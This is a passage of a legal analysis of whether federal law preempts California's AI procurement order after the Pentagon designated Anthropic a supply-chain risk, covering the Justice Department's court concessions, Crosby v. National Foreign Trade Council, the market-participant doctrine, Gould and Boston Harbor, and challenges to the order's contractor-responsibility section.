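| Section 3252 | Secretary of defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | Buying from the vendor for national security systems | Pentagon buyers, and contractors working on those systems | None |
| Section 4713 | Head of a federal agency | Buying the vendor's technology, directly or through a subcontractor | That agency and its contractors | None |
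| Exclusion or removal order | Secretary of homeland security, secretary of defense or director of national intelligence | Buying from the vendor, or keeping its products on federal systems | Federal agencies, and contractors in their federal work | None, except the loss of some federal catalogues |
| Commerce rules on foreign technology | Secretary of commerce | Selling, importing, installing or using the technology | Anyone subject to American jurisdiction | Stops the purchase, because the vendor may not sell |
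| Treasury sanctions | Treasury, under a presidential emergency order | Almost all dealings with the listed person or company | Americans and anyone in the United States | Stops the purchase, because banks and sellers may not take part |

### What the Justice Department told the court

Hegseth's February 27 ban on "any commercial activity" between military contractors and Anthropic would have made an exclusion hard to distinguish from a prohibition. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that Amazon and Google are major Pentagon contractors and also supply the cloud computing on which Anthropic depends. The ban would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It would also have stopped a reseller with a single Army contract from selling Claude to California.

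The government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, gave up that position at a hearing on March 24. He told Judge Lin that he knew of no power the Pentagon had to stop its contractors from using Anthropic outside defense work, according to Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action*. Lin then asked about a company that sells toilet paper to the military and uses Claude in its own business. A spectator's account, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), quotes his answer from the official transcript: "For non-DoW work, that is my understanding." When she asked about an IT services provider, he said its nondefense work was not the department's concern "at this point".

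Hamilton also conceded that a contractor with an ordinary license could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system without violating the section 3252 designation. According to Wiley, the government's position was that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor. The Pentagon could still tell its contractors not to use Claude in this way, but it would need some other authority.

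Not all of these statements apply to the remaining designation, which was made under section 4713. Hamilton's remark about nondefense work concerned the department's authorities in general, so it should also hold for section 4713. His concession about Claude Code concerned only section 3252, and A&O Shearman warns that the Pentagon might read section 4713 to cover that use. After the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the section 4713 designation in April, MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that the designation blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

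The Washington Examiner's *Judge suggests Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ label is ‘punishing’ Anthropic* quotes Hamilton's careful reference to the department's "present concern", and the government would not agree to an order blocking the contractor ban. By August Hegseth had still not withdrawn the ban, though no statute supported it. The Northern District of California held that the ban had been a real order with real consequences, partly because the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by declining to renew contracts with companies that ignored it. Lin's injunction now forbids that. A supplier that earns most of its money from the military may still be nervous about selling Claude to a state, even if the law clearly allows it.

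### States that also do federal work

A state university with a Pentagon contract must obey the exclusions that apply to that contract. Suppose engineers at the university design a sonar system for the Navy. If the contract bars Anthropic's products, they cannot use Claude to write the sonar software or draft the reports they owe the Navy, but the history department can still use it freely. In practice, this is hard to manage because universities like to buy one license for everyone, and an engineer could break the Navy contract by pasting a few paragraphs of a report into Claude. The university would need separate accounts or a written rule for the lab, and might decide that dropping Claude was easier.

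Much university research is funded by grants, which federal procurement rules do not govern. A lab with a Pentagon grant could use Claude unless the department restricted it in the grant's terms. But if the lab processes sensitive federal information under a contract, section 4713 can cover that work even though the state owns the computers.

The National Guard is harder to classify. A governor commands a state's Guard unless the president calls it into federal service, and the federal government often pays for its duty even while the governor is in command. Like any other state agency, a Guard crew fighting a wildfire on state pay, with state laptops and a state license for Claude, is not bound by a federal exclusion. But the Pentagon owns much of the Guard's equipment and runs networks that Guard units use. An instruction like the March 5 memo, which covered every military system and network,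 would apply to those networks whoever was in command. Federal officers stationed in each state also buy for the Guard with federal money, under federal procurement rules.

The president may also withhold federal money and equipment from a state's National Guard if the state does not follow federal requirements for the Guard. A governor who insisted on using an excluded vendor for the Guard's federally funded training could put that support at risk. The governor's position would be much stronger for wildfire work paid for by the state.

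A company that resells software to both California and the Pentagon must keep an excluded product out of its Pentagon orders, but may sell the same product to California under a state contract. If it offers the product through a shared federal catalogue and an exclusion order applies, it must remove the product from that catalogue, even if some of the customers are cities. A reseller's main risk is the "responsible source" power in section 4713. An aggressive contracting officer might argue that a company relying heavily on Anthropic is an unfit supplier, although punishing it for sales to a state would be hard to reconcile with what Hamilton told the court. To protect its supply, a state could sign directly with the vendor or choose a reseller with little military business.

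State computers also connect to federal ones. State police search FBI databases, for example, and state tax offices receive federal tax records. That connection alone does not make a state system federal. The definition of a national security system covers a system that an outside organization runs "on behalf of" a federal agency, so a classified network that a state university operates for the Navy could qualify. A state tax office's system would not qualify if the office runs it for its own purposes, even if it receives federal data.

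Federal agencies can still protect the data they share with states. The FBI and the Internal Revenue Service already set security rules for states that receive their data, and either could require a state to keep a particular vendor's products away from that data. The state's duty would then come from the law and the agreement governing access to the data, not from the Pentagon's designation. It would also be narrower than a general ban, because the state could still use the vendor on systems that never handle federal data.

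## When a purchasing rule obstructs a federal statute

Obstacle preemption can invalidate a state's purchasing rule even where no federal exclusion binds the state, as it did with the Massachusetts Burma law in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*. Anyone suing over a looser state rule would probably begin with that decision.

### The Massachusetts Burma law

In June 1996 Massachusetts legislators restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, which was then under military rule. Waxman, Ogden and colleagues recount in *Natsios v. National Foreign Trade Council*, the federal government's brief in the case, that the bill's main sponsor called it "foreign policy" and said its goal was free elections in Burma.

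State officials had to keep a "restricted purchase list" and update it at least every three months. A company belonged on the list if it had operations, leases, franchises or distribution agreements in Burma, provided goods or services to the Burmese government, or promoted imports of Burmese gems, timber, oil or gas. A company also belonged on the list if its parent or sister company had such ties. News organizations and providers of international telecommunications were exempt.

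Agencies could still buy medical supplies from listed companies, as well as essential goods that too few other firms offered. They could also accept a listed company's bid if every unlisted company's bid was more than 10 percent higher. A listed company bidding $100,000 would lose to an unlisted rival bidding $109,000 but beat one bidding $111,000.

Massachusetts agencies bought about $2 billion of goods and services a year, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's analysis *Foreign Affairs, Federalism, and Well-Meaning Mischief*, written soon after the ruling. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organization, credits the law with driving Apple and Hewlett-Packard out of Burma. At least nineteen city governments passed similar laws.

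### The federal sanctions

Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress passed its own sanctions. It cut off most aid to the Burmese government, told American representatives at international lenders to vote against loans to Burma, and denied visas to Burmese officials. These measures would last until the president certified that Burma had made substantial progress on human rights and democracy.

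Congress also let the president ban new investment in Burma by "United States persons", and required a ban if the regime harmed, rearrested or exiled the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi or repressed the democratic opposition on a large scale. The ban could not cover contracts to buy or sell goods, services or technology. The president was to work with Southeast Asian and other trading nations on a common strategy, and could waive any of the federal sanctions for national security reasons. President Clinton imposed the investment ban in May 1997. Congress did not say whether states could keep their own sanctions.

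The National Foreign Trade Council, an association of companies engaged in foreign commerce, had 34 members on the Massachusetts list in 1998. Three members had left Burma since the state law passed. The council sued that April, and Judge Joseph Tauro ruled for it in November, as the court file in Bloomberg Law's *National Foreign v. Baker, et al* (2011) records. The federal appeals court in Boston agreed in 1999, holding that the state law intruded on foreign affairs, burdened foreign commerce, and conflicted with the federal sanctions. The Supreme Court affirmed on June 19, 2000, relying only on the conflict with the federal sanctions.

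### Three conflicts with the federal sanctions

Justice Souter, writing for seven justices in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), applied the *Hines* test of whether a state law is an obstacle to the full purposes of Congress. He found that Massachusetts had undermined three parts of the federal plan.

- Presidential discretion: Congress had let the president tighten, relax or suspend sanctions as events required. The Massachusetts restrictions took effect immediately and had no end date. If Burma's rulers had offered to free prisoners in return for economic relief, the president could have lifted the federal sanctions but not the state's, and so would have had less to bargain with.
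- Limited scope: Congress had chosen a moderate level of pressure, aimed at new investment by Americans. Massachusetts also penalized foreign companies, companies already in Burma, and companies that merely sold goods there. In Souter's view, the conduct that Congress left alone was as much a part of its policy as the conduct it restricted.
- Multilateral diplomacy: Congress wanted the president to build a coalition. Japan, the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations all protested against the state law, and Japan and the EU filed complaints at the World Trade Organization. A State Department official said that high-level talks with Europe had often been about Massachusetts instead of Burma.

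Massachusetts replied that it shared Congress's goal and that companies could comply with both sets of sanctions. The federal lawyers, Waxman and colleagues, agreed about the goal and wrote that the only dispute was whether a state could take this sort of action to reach it. Souter answered that a "common end hardly neutralizes conflicting means". Congress had decided how much pressure to apply as well as the goal, so extra pressure from a state could defeat the federal policy even though the state shared that goal.

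Massachusetts also argued that Congress had given the president discretion over federal sanctions only, and had left state sanctions to the states. Souter called this a "cramped view of Congress's intent". He thought it unlikely that Congress would let the president suspend sanctions to protect national security while letting the state act against that judgment. This passage in the opinion would help the federal government most in a dispute with California.

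Congress had known about the Massachusetts law and had not expressly overridden it, but this did not help the state. Souter found that silence ambiguous, since members of Congress may have relied on courts to find any conflict. He also rejected the defense that the state was only spending its own money.

### What the Court left undecided

The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000)* (2006) calls the case perhaps the most important encounter of its era between federalism and foreign affairs, but the ruling was narrow. Souter did not decide whether Massachusetts would have lost if Congress had never passed a Burma statute. He left open whether the presumption against preemption applies in such cases, because he found the conflict strong enough to overcome it anyway. He also did not decide whether the many state and local boycotts of South Africa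 in the 1980s had been lawful.

Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, pointed out that Congress could in effect reverse the result by approving state measures like the one in Massachusetts, because the decision depended on what Congress had intended. This also limits the ruling's reach, since courts must determine what Congress intended for each federal statute separately.

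Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that the state law was invalid but refused to join Souter's opinion. He objected to the footnotes in which Souter quoted the sponsors' speeches and discussed rejected bills. In his view, the only reliable evidence of what a majority of both houses intended is the text they voted for, and that text made the conflict obvious. Scalia did not challenge the *Hines* test, and he accepted that the state law had impeded the president's diplomacy.

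### Using *Crosby* against a looser state rule

Federal lawyers could make a similar argument against California. Congress gave the defense secretary discretion to decide that a vendor is too risky. An exclusion costs the vendor money, which gives it a reason to change its product or its terms. A state that keeps buying from the vendor reduces that loss, so the secretary has less leverage over the vendor, just as the president had less leverage over Burma. The argument fails if any of these claims is wrong.

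The secretary has discretion, but it is much narrower than the president's in *Crosby*. The president's power over Burma covered investment by any American, while sections 3252 and 4713 give the secretary authority only over the Pentagon's own purchases.

The U.S. Congress's *SECURE Technology Act* (2018), which contains section 4713, also divides the judgment among many officials. Congress made the head of each agency responsible for "avoiding, mitigating, accepting, or transferring" the risks in what it buys. The Department of Energy could therefore accept a risk that the Pentagon avoids. When one agency buys through another, the agency funding the purchase usually has this duty. Since Congress allowed federal agencies to disagree about a vendor, it is hard to see how a state's disagreement frustrates a single national judgment. A government-wide exclusion order would come closer to a national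 judgment, but Congress provided for exceptions even then.

Federal lawyers would answer that Massachusetts also argued that the president's discretion covered only federal measures, and lost. But the Massachusetts law limited what the president could offer Burma's rulers, because he could not lift the state's sanctions. If California buys Claude, the defense secretary can still keep it off every Pentagon system, and can tighten or lift the exclusion whenever he likes. The purchase would not reduce any power that section 3252 or section 4713 gives him.

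The claim that a designation works by economic pressure fits Hegseth's February ultimatum and contractor ban better than it fits the statutes, though the 2018 act gives it some support. When the interagency council recommends an exclusion order, it must, where practicable, tell the company what steps might lead the council to withdraw the recommendation. Congress evidently expected some companies to fix a problem to keep their federal sales.

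But a company that wants federal sales back already has a reason to fix the problem, whether or not states keep buying from it. Other provisions suggest that Congress was not trying to inflict the greatest possible loss. Section 3252 requires officials to rule out milder measures first, which would be odd in a law with that aim. The secrecy that the U.S. Code allows about the reasons for an exclusion would also be odd, because an official who wanted the whole country to stop buying from a company would need to explain why publicly. The 2018 act likewise keeps the council's notice to a company confidential until officials issue an order.

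The government would also take a serious risk by making this argument in court. The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation because it accepted that Claude was a risk to Pentagon systems. If government lawyers now described the designation as a way to cut Anthropic's income, they would support Lin's finding that Hegseth was punishing the company. They would also have to account for Hamilton's concession in March about contractors' nondefense work.

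State purchases would probably weaken any such pressure, at least slightly, and a small effect might be enough for a court to find obstruction. The Foreign Policy Research Institute described the Massachusetts law's effect on national policy as arguably minor, and noted that the appeals court considered what would happen if other states copied it. If most states signed agreements like California's, losing its Pentagon business could have little effect on Anthropic.

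But private customers soften the loss in the same way, and Congress left them free to buy. The part of *Crosby* about limited scope helps California, because Massachusetts lost partly for penalizing business that Congress had chosen to permit, and California is doing business of that kind. The challenger would also need evidence like the foreign protests and derailed meetings that persuaded Souter. A Pentagon official might testify that state contracts had stiffened Anthropic's resistance, and a judge could believe it, but the testimony would matter only if Congress had wanted the Pentagon to pressure the company into giving in.

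*Crosby*'s third conflict has no equivalent in a dispute over an American vendor, because neither procurement section directs anyone to negotiate with other governments.

A narrower argument about security would have a better chance, because section 4713 can apply to a state's own computers when they process sensitive federal information under a contract. If a state required all its agencies, including a university lab that handles such information for the Pentagon, to use an excluded product, it would be putting the product where Congress had let the Pentagon keep it out. California's order does not create this conflict because it requires no agency to buy from anyone.

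Under the present statutes, then, the *Crosby* argument against California is weak. The state can point out that Congress made exclusion orders binding only on executive agencies. That is better evidence than Congress's failure to forbid state purchases, which is not enough alone under Souter's treatment of silence.

### A broader federal purpose

Congress could make the argument for preemption much stronger by passing a statute that declares that no public body should support a vendor that threatens national security, and that lets the president exclude such vendors, ease the exclusion in return for concessions, or waive it. A state that kept buying from an excluded vendor would then weaken leverage that Congress had created and given to the president alone. The state would probably lose under *Crosby* even if the statute did not mention state law.

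Deeks and Eichensehr urge Congress to state in its national security statutes whether states may act. They also ask judges to rely on the narrowest available theory of preemption, so that a ruling on one state's policy displaces no more state law than necessary. A clear provision on vendor exclusions would keep states from signing contracts that a court might later undo because they conflict with a purpose not written in the statute.

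Officials could not achieve the same thing just by adding a broader purpose to an exclusion order, because obstacle preemption protects the purposes of Congress, which officials cannot enlarge. The council has to explain the scope of any order it recommends, which gives it room to describe a wide danger. But Congress authorized these orders to "reduce supply chain risk" in federal purchasing. If an order's stated aim were to deprive a company of income, a judge would have to ask whether the officials had authority to pursue that aim.

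Factual findings would help the government more. An order might include evidence that attackers could use a vendor's software on state networks to get into federal ones. State purchases would then increase the risk that Congress told officials to reduce, and a state rule that encouraged those purchases would be harder to defend. The government published no such finding about Claude, and its stated worries were about the military's own use of the model.

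### Justice Thomas's objection to obstacle preemption

Thomas accepted the *Hines* test in *Crosby* but rejected it nine years later in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued the manufacturer under Vermont law for failing to warn of the danger. The company argued that the suit interfered with federal regulation of drug labels. The Supreme Court ruled for Levine, and Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that he could "no longer assent" to obstacle preemption.

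Thomas bases his objection on how laws are made under the Constitution. A bill becomes supreme over state law only after both houses pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. Nobody voted on the general purposes that judges later attribute to the statute. Thomas added that legislators compromise, so a judge who strikes down every state law that hinders a statute's main goal may give its supporters more than they could pass. Scalia's complaint in *Crosby* supports the same conclusion, since a purpose taken from a sponsor's speech has no more legal force than the speech. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Thomas urged the Court to abandon the doctrine openly, and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him.

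The main argument on the other side is that no legislature can list every way a state might undercut a law. In *Crosby*, Souter quoted an older ruling that what a statute necessarily implies has the same force as what it expresses. Congress had given the president power to bargain with Burma, and that power would have been much weaker if each state could keep its own sanctions in place. A judge who ignored this because the statute did not mention Massachusetts would arguably fail to give effect to the words Congress did use.

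Thomas would instead compare the ordinary meaning of the two laws and look for a direct conflict. Two laws can conflict directly even when people can obey both, for example if a state forbids something that federal law gives them a right to do. Massachusetts would have had a much better defense in *Crosby* under this approach. Congress had exempted ordinary trade with Burma from the federal ban, but that exemption probably did not give companies a right to trade there without losing a state customer. The state would still have had to answer the claims about foreign affairs and foreign commerce.

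California needs this change less than Massachusetts did, because its position is stronger even under the *Hines* test. The change would mainly let California win sooner. Nothing in section 3252 or section 4713 gives the defense secretary a right to have states stop buying from a company, and a judge following Thomas would stop there without debating whether Congress wanted economic pressure. The larger effect would be on stricter state rules. A company that a state refuses to buy from can now argue, as the trade council did, that the state has upset a careful federal balance. Thomas would require the company to find that balance in the words of a statute. A future Congress that wanted states to respect federal exclusions would likewise have to enact a rule that the state's purchases contradict, because a declaration of broad purpose would not be enough.

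## When a state is buying and when it is regulating

Massachusetts argued in *Crosby* that its Burma law was only a choice about how to spend state money, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in a footnote. California would make a similar argument for its order on AI purchasing, with better prospects for some parts of the order than for others. It would claim to be a market participant, meaning an ordinary buyer or seller, rather than a regulator. A state can use this defense to avoid Commerce Clause limits and to show that a federal statute does not preempt its action, and it can succeed on one and fail on the other.

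### Trading under the Commerce Clause

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states and with foreign nations. Courts have long held that it also stops states from heavily burdening that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this unwritten limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The Supreme Court first exempted a state buyer in 1976, in *Hughes v. Alexandria Scrap*. Maryland paid a bounty for each abandoned car that a processor turned into scrap, and it demanded more paperwork from processors outside the state. The justices accepted that this reduced trade between states, but they upheld the program because Maryland had entered the market and bid up the price without forbidding anyone to sell a wreck elsewhere.

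The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reeves, Inc. v. Stake* (1980) applied the exemption to a state acting as a seller. South Dakota ran a cement plant that sold about 40 percent of its output to buyers in other states in the 1970s. Reeves, a Wyoming concrete company, bought 95 percent of its cement from the plant. When supplies ran short in 1978, South Dakota served its own residents first, and Reeves had to cut production by 76 percent. Five justices upheld the policy, reasoning that the Commerce Clause mainly restrains taxes and regulations that impede private trade, and that a state engaged in trade may choose its customers as any merchant does.

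In 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court let Boston's mayor require builders on city-funded projects to draw at least half their workers from the city, because everyone affected was in effect working for the city. Alaska later offered 49 million board feet of state timber at a reduced price, on condition that the buyer partly process the logs in Alaska. A company that shipped whole logs to Japan sued. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices wrote that a state may burden commerce in the market where it trades, but may not use its contracts to regulate a different market. They concluded that Alaska had done so, because it sold timber but had no part in processing it. They added that if a condition needed no connection to the subject of the contract, Boston could have required every employer that did business with the city to meet a quota of residents on all its projects.

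Only those four justices joined this part of the opinion. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, called the distinction "artificial and unconvincing". He pointed out that Alaska could have achieved the same result by selling its timber only to companies with mills in the state or by subsidizing the mills. The appeals court in the Burma case nevertheless relied on the four justices' rule.

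### When a federal statute is in the way

Wisconsin kept a list of companies that had broken the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on unions and collective bargaining, three times in five years. A company was listed only after federal courts had enforced the findings against it, and state buyers then had to refuse its products for three years. Wisconsin listed Gould Inc. in 1982 because of four orders against its divisions. None of the divisions was in Wisconsin, and Gould no longer owned any of them.

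In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Gould, which Wisconsin had barred from state contracts for repeated violations of federal labor law. Wisconsin conceded that it wanted to deter such violations, and Justice Harry Blackmun found no other purpose believable, since the ban applied automatically whatever the company was selling. He called it "tantamount to regulation". Congress had put a single agency, the National Labor Relations Board, in charge of enforcing the National Labor Relations Act, and had chosen remedies that correct violations rather than punish them, but Wisconsin had added a punishment. At least four other states had passed similar laws, and each one further reduced the Board's control over enforcement.

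The list could also punish a company for defending itself. An employer that believed the Board had wrongly approved a union election could get court review only by refusing to bargain and waiting for the Board to bring a case. One of Gould's violations arose this way.

Blackmun also refused to apply the Commerce Clause exemption to a conflict with a federal statute. The exemption covers what a state may do when Congress has been silent, and here Congress had acted. Private buyers may boycott companies that break labor law, but he thought a government's greater power justified special restraints on its spending. He allowed that a state spending rule might survive if it affected only the edge of a federal scheme, addressed a real procurement constraint or local economic need, or did something Congress had left to the states.

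Blackmun returned to the subject in 1993, in the U.S. Supreme Court decision usually known as *Boston Harbor*. A federal court had ordered a Massachusetts water agency to clean up sewage pollution in the harbor, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion over ten years, and had made no allowance for strikes. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement in which the construction unions promised not to strike for ten years, and the agency required every contractor to accept its terms. Nonunion builders sued, arguing that the National Labor Relations Act preempted the requirement, but the Court unanimously rejected their argument.

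Blackmun wrote that preemption applies only to state regulation, and that the agency was acting like a private owner with a large project and a deadline. Its requirement covered only that project, which it wanted to finish quickly and cheaply. Congress had also expressly allowed private construction employers to sign such agreements. The agency would have had a much harder case if it had refused to hire any contractor that used nonunion workers anywhere.

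A state's motive matters more in preemption cases than under the Commerce Clause. Maryland's bounty served a public goal, clearing wrecks off the roads, and the state still kept its exemption. In *Boston Harbor*, by contrast, Blackmun's opinion protected a state that buys "with no interest in setting policy".

Massachusetts defended its Burma law as an exercise of its spending power, but Souter, citing *Gould*, replied that this does not reduce the potential for conflict with a federal statute. He did not have to decide whether Massachusetts was a market participant under the Commerce Clause, because that status would not have saved a law that conflicted with the federal sanctions. A challenger still has to find a federal statute that the purchasing rule obstructs, so his footnote doesn't make every state purchase vulnerable.

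### The Burma law and foreign commerce

Before the Burma case reached the Supreme Court, the First Circuit (1999), the appeals court for most of New England, did decide the Commerce Clause question. It held that Massachusetts had stopped being a market participant and become a regulator. Boston had set terms for work that the city was paying for, while Massachusetts was setting terms for business in Burma unrelated to what the companies sold to the state. The trade council's lawyers compared this to refusing to buy from companies that do business in American states whose policies Massachusetts dislikes, and the judges thought such a rule would be plainly unconstitutional.

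Massachusetts tried to distinguish *Gould* by pointing out that Wisconsin had punished companies for past conduct, while a company could get off the Burma list by leaving Burma. That did not persuade the judges. The distinction is weak because a rule that lets a company escape by changing its conduct abroad puts more pressure on that conduct than a punishment for past conduct does.

The judges also doubted that the exemption covers foreign commerce. A foreign government that objects to a boycott has little reason to care whether the state acted as a buyer or a lawmaker, and may retaliate against the whole country either way. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, had taken the opposite view in 1990 when it upheld a Pennsylvania law favoring American products. The First Circuit declined to follow it but left the question for another case.

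Without the exemption, the Massachusetts law failed because it singled out trade with one foreign country, interfered with the federal government's ability to speak with one voice on foreign trade, and tried to control conduct outside the United States. The state argued that a listed company could still win a contract by underbidding its rivals by ten percent, but the judges saw no real difference between this requirement and exclusion.

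The Supreme Court affirmed the result but expressly declined to rule on this part of the decision, so federal judges in California do not have to follow it. That part would matter most if California refused a foreign vendor over its conduct abroad. Keeping Anthropic available to California agencies places no burden on foreign trade.

### A working test

The cases suggest asking whether a purchasing rule concerns the quality, price or risk of what the state is buying, or the vendor's conduct elsewhere. Boston could set terms for its own building projects, but Wisconsin could not use its purchases to penalize companies for labor disputes in other states.

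A state that refuses an AI model because it leaks the private data employees type into it is judging the product. If the state refuses the same model because the vendor also licenses it to a police force in another country, the product is no worse for state employees, and the state is using its purchasing power to change how the vendor deals with other customers.

The test has to allow for conduct elsewhere that bears on risk. A company that bribed officials in Ohio may well try it in California, so a buyer can reasonably consider the bribery if it is trying to predict how the company will behave under the new contract. It helps the state if officials weigh the facts of each case and a company can regain eligibility by fixing the problem. An automatic ban triggered by a list looks much more like a penalty.

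A purchasing rule that fails the test is treated as regulation, which is invalid only if it conflicts with a federal statute, burdens interstate or foreign commerce too heavily, or violates some other constitutional limit. A rule that passes is much easier to defend, because the state can rely on *Reeves* against a Commerce Clause claim and on *Boston Harbor* against a preemption claim.

### Sections 1 and 2 of California's order

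Section 2, the security officer's review of federal designations, easily counts as buying rather than regulating. The officer judges the risk of buying from a company, and no vendor has to do or promise anything. Congress left private companies free to keep buying from a vendor that the Pentagon excludes, so California would be acting as a private buyer could. The state would weaken its claim to be acting as a buyer if it called designations improper merely because it opposed federal policy, since it would then have an interest in setting policy. Morgan Lewis sees a greater risk of a preemption challenge where the state makes its own supply chain finding for a contract that uses federal money.

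Section 1 is harder to classify because its effect will depend on the wording of the certifications. Newsom asked two departments to recommend certifications requiring bidders to "attest to and explain" their safeguards against three kinds of misuse. The California Governor's Office lists illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent; models that display harmful bias; and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful detention and surveillance.

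Much of this concerns the product being bought. A school district buying a chatbot has good reason to ask whether students could get it to produce sexual images of their classmates. An agency that uses a model to sort benefit applications needs to know whether it discriminates against applicants because of their race. But the order refers to preventing misuse of the vendor's technologies in general, not just in the state's own use. A certification about whether a vendor's other customers use its model for surveillance would concern conduct outside the state's purchase.

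The Government Contractor (2026), a trade journal, expects California's terms to affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. But a large outside effect is not enough to turn buying into regulation. In *Reeves*, the Court treated the state as a market participant even though Reeves lost most of its cement. If California asks for a safer model for its own offices and the vendor decides that it is cheaper to sell everyone that model, the vendor has made that choice. In *South-Central Timber*, the four justices condemned an outside effect that Alaska had written into the contract.

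The departments could avoid most of the difficulty by asking about the model version the state is buying and how the state plans to use it. They could also use the answers to compare bids. Requiring a particular answer about a vendor's other customers would be much riskier.

No general federal statute on AI vendors' safeguards preempts state purchasing rules as the National Labor Relations Act did in *Gould*. In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome, but to preserve "state government procurement and use of AI". According to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), the order seems designed to fit within that exception. The framework is only a proposal, and if Congress enacted the exception in those words, courts would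 still have to decide whether asking about a vendor's other customers counts as procurement.

### Section 3 and *Gould*

In section 3, Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the rules on contractor responsibility, including the state's powers to suspend contractors or declare them ineligible. The aim is to deny state contracts to entities that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. His examples include free speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination and surveillance.

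This part of the order is the most exposed to challenge because it closely resembles Wisconsin's list. A court's finding would trigger the exclusion, even if it did not involve the product on offer or anything the company did in California. The order sets no minimum number of violations, while Wisconsin required three. It also does not specify which courts count or whether a company is ineligible while it appeals. Read literally, the order could exclude a company over a single foreign court ruling about its conduct abroad, and the First Circuit's objections would then apply as well.

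The rule could also perversely favor companies that settle privacy lawsuits over those that contest them. A company that settles usually avoids a judicial finding, while one that believes it acted lawfully, contests the case and loses would be ineligible. Blackmun thought a punitive sanction especially inappropriate for an employer who had challenged the Board in good faith and lost, and companies could make a similar objection here.

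The decision in *Gould* depended on a federal scheme that left states almost no room to add their own remedies. Privacy and civil rights law leaves them more room, which helps California a good deal. Federal civil rights statutes generally allow states to give more protection, and California enforces its own privacy law. If a court found that a company had broken that privacy law, it is hard to see which federal scheme excluding the company would interfere with. The risk of preemption rises when the finding rests on a federal statute with its own detailed set of penalties, or when the company was working for the federal government.

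### Companies that work for the federal government

The Supremacy Clause protects federal operations from the states even where no statute preempts state law. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or those it deals with. *Within Bounds* (Rubenstein, 2026) explains that private contractors seldom count as part of the government under the ban on direct regulation, so most disputes about them concern discrimination. A state may apply its ordinary safety, wage and consumer laws to a federal contractor, even if this raises the federal government's costs, as long as it treats comparable companies the same way.

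In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit struck down California's ban on private immigration detention centers because it would have removed a whole category of detention capacity that federal immigration authorities relied on. In *CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025), the Third Circuit rejected a similar law, partly because it believed New Jersey had meant to obstruct federal detention. Rubenstein thinks judges should look at how a state has drawn its line rather than at its motives, but he advises officials to be ready to defend their motives.

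Suppose a company runs surveillance software for federal immigration officers and also sells scheduling software to California's parks department. A court finds that the surveillance broke the law, and California stops buying the scheduling software. The state has penalized the company for work it did for a federal agency, even though the scheduling software works as well as before. If the same rule also excludes a retailer that spied on its customers and a landlord that discriminated against tenants, California can argue that it treats all companies alike. If the rule's wording or enforcement catches only companies that work for immigration authorities, the company has a strong claim of discrimination. It could also argue preemption if federal officials specifically directed the conduct.

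Rubenstein believes that immunity does not apply when a state controls its own institutions, and that a state may even forbid its agencies to contract with federal contractors. He relies on *McHenry County v. Raoul* (2022), in which the Seventh Circuit let Illinois stop its counties from holding detainees for immigration authorities. But Illinois was only refusing to take part in federal work. Under section 3, California could withhold unrelated business from a private company because of its past federal work. A judge who took seriously Blackmun's view of government spending might well see that as a penalty for dealing with the federal government.

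In August 2026, Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Because section 3 refers to "entities," read literally it would also call for rules that stop state bodies, including public universities, from contracting with the Department of Defense. Newsom presumably meant companies, and the recommendations could easily make that clear.

### California's best reply

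California could first point out that sections 1 and 3 only asked officials for recommendations, so a court has nothing to strike down until the state adopts a rule. Its stronger answer is that section 3 concerns contractor responsibility, the ordinary judgment every public buyer makes about whether a company is fit to hold a contract. The federal government makes the same judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* distinguishes exclusions that Congress writes into statutes as punishments, which are often mandatory, from administrative exclusions under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Federal agencies may impose administrative exclusions on contractors whom a court has convicted or found civilly liable.

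State agencies give their software suppliers tax records, medical files and the addresses of people hiding from abusive partners. A company that a court has found to have misused personal data is riskier to trust with that information, whoever its victims were. On this view, the finding is relevant to choosing a supplier, and section 3 addresses the kind of procurement concern that Blackmun said might justify a spending rule.

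The reply would be most convincing if officials had to consider how serious and recent the violation was, whether the company had corrected it, and whether it bears on the contract. Calling a rule a responsibility standard will not be enough to avoid preemption. In *CF&I Steel v. Bay Area Rapid Transit District*, a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held that federal law preempted a transit agency's attempt to use a trustworthiness standard against a bidder.

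Opponents would quote the line in the order's preamble about using procurement to shape market behavior. California can answer a Commerce Clause claim by citing Maryland's payments for wrecked cars, which were also meant to change behavior. The line is more damaging to California's defense against a preemption claim, because it suggests an interest in setting policy, which was missing in *Boston Harbor*. The state would then do better to argue that no federal statute occupies the subject.

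The responsibility argument also fits some of Newsom's examples better than others. A judgment for unlawful surveillance is good evidence about whether to trust a company with residents' data, but a judgment that it fired an employee for speaking at a public meeting has little bearing on its payroll software. A rule that excluded the company anyway would be hard to distinguish from Wisconsin's.

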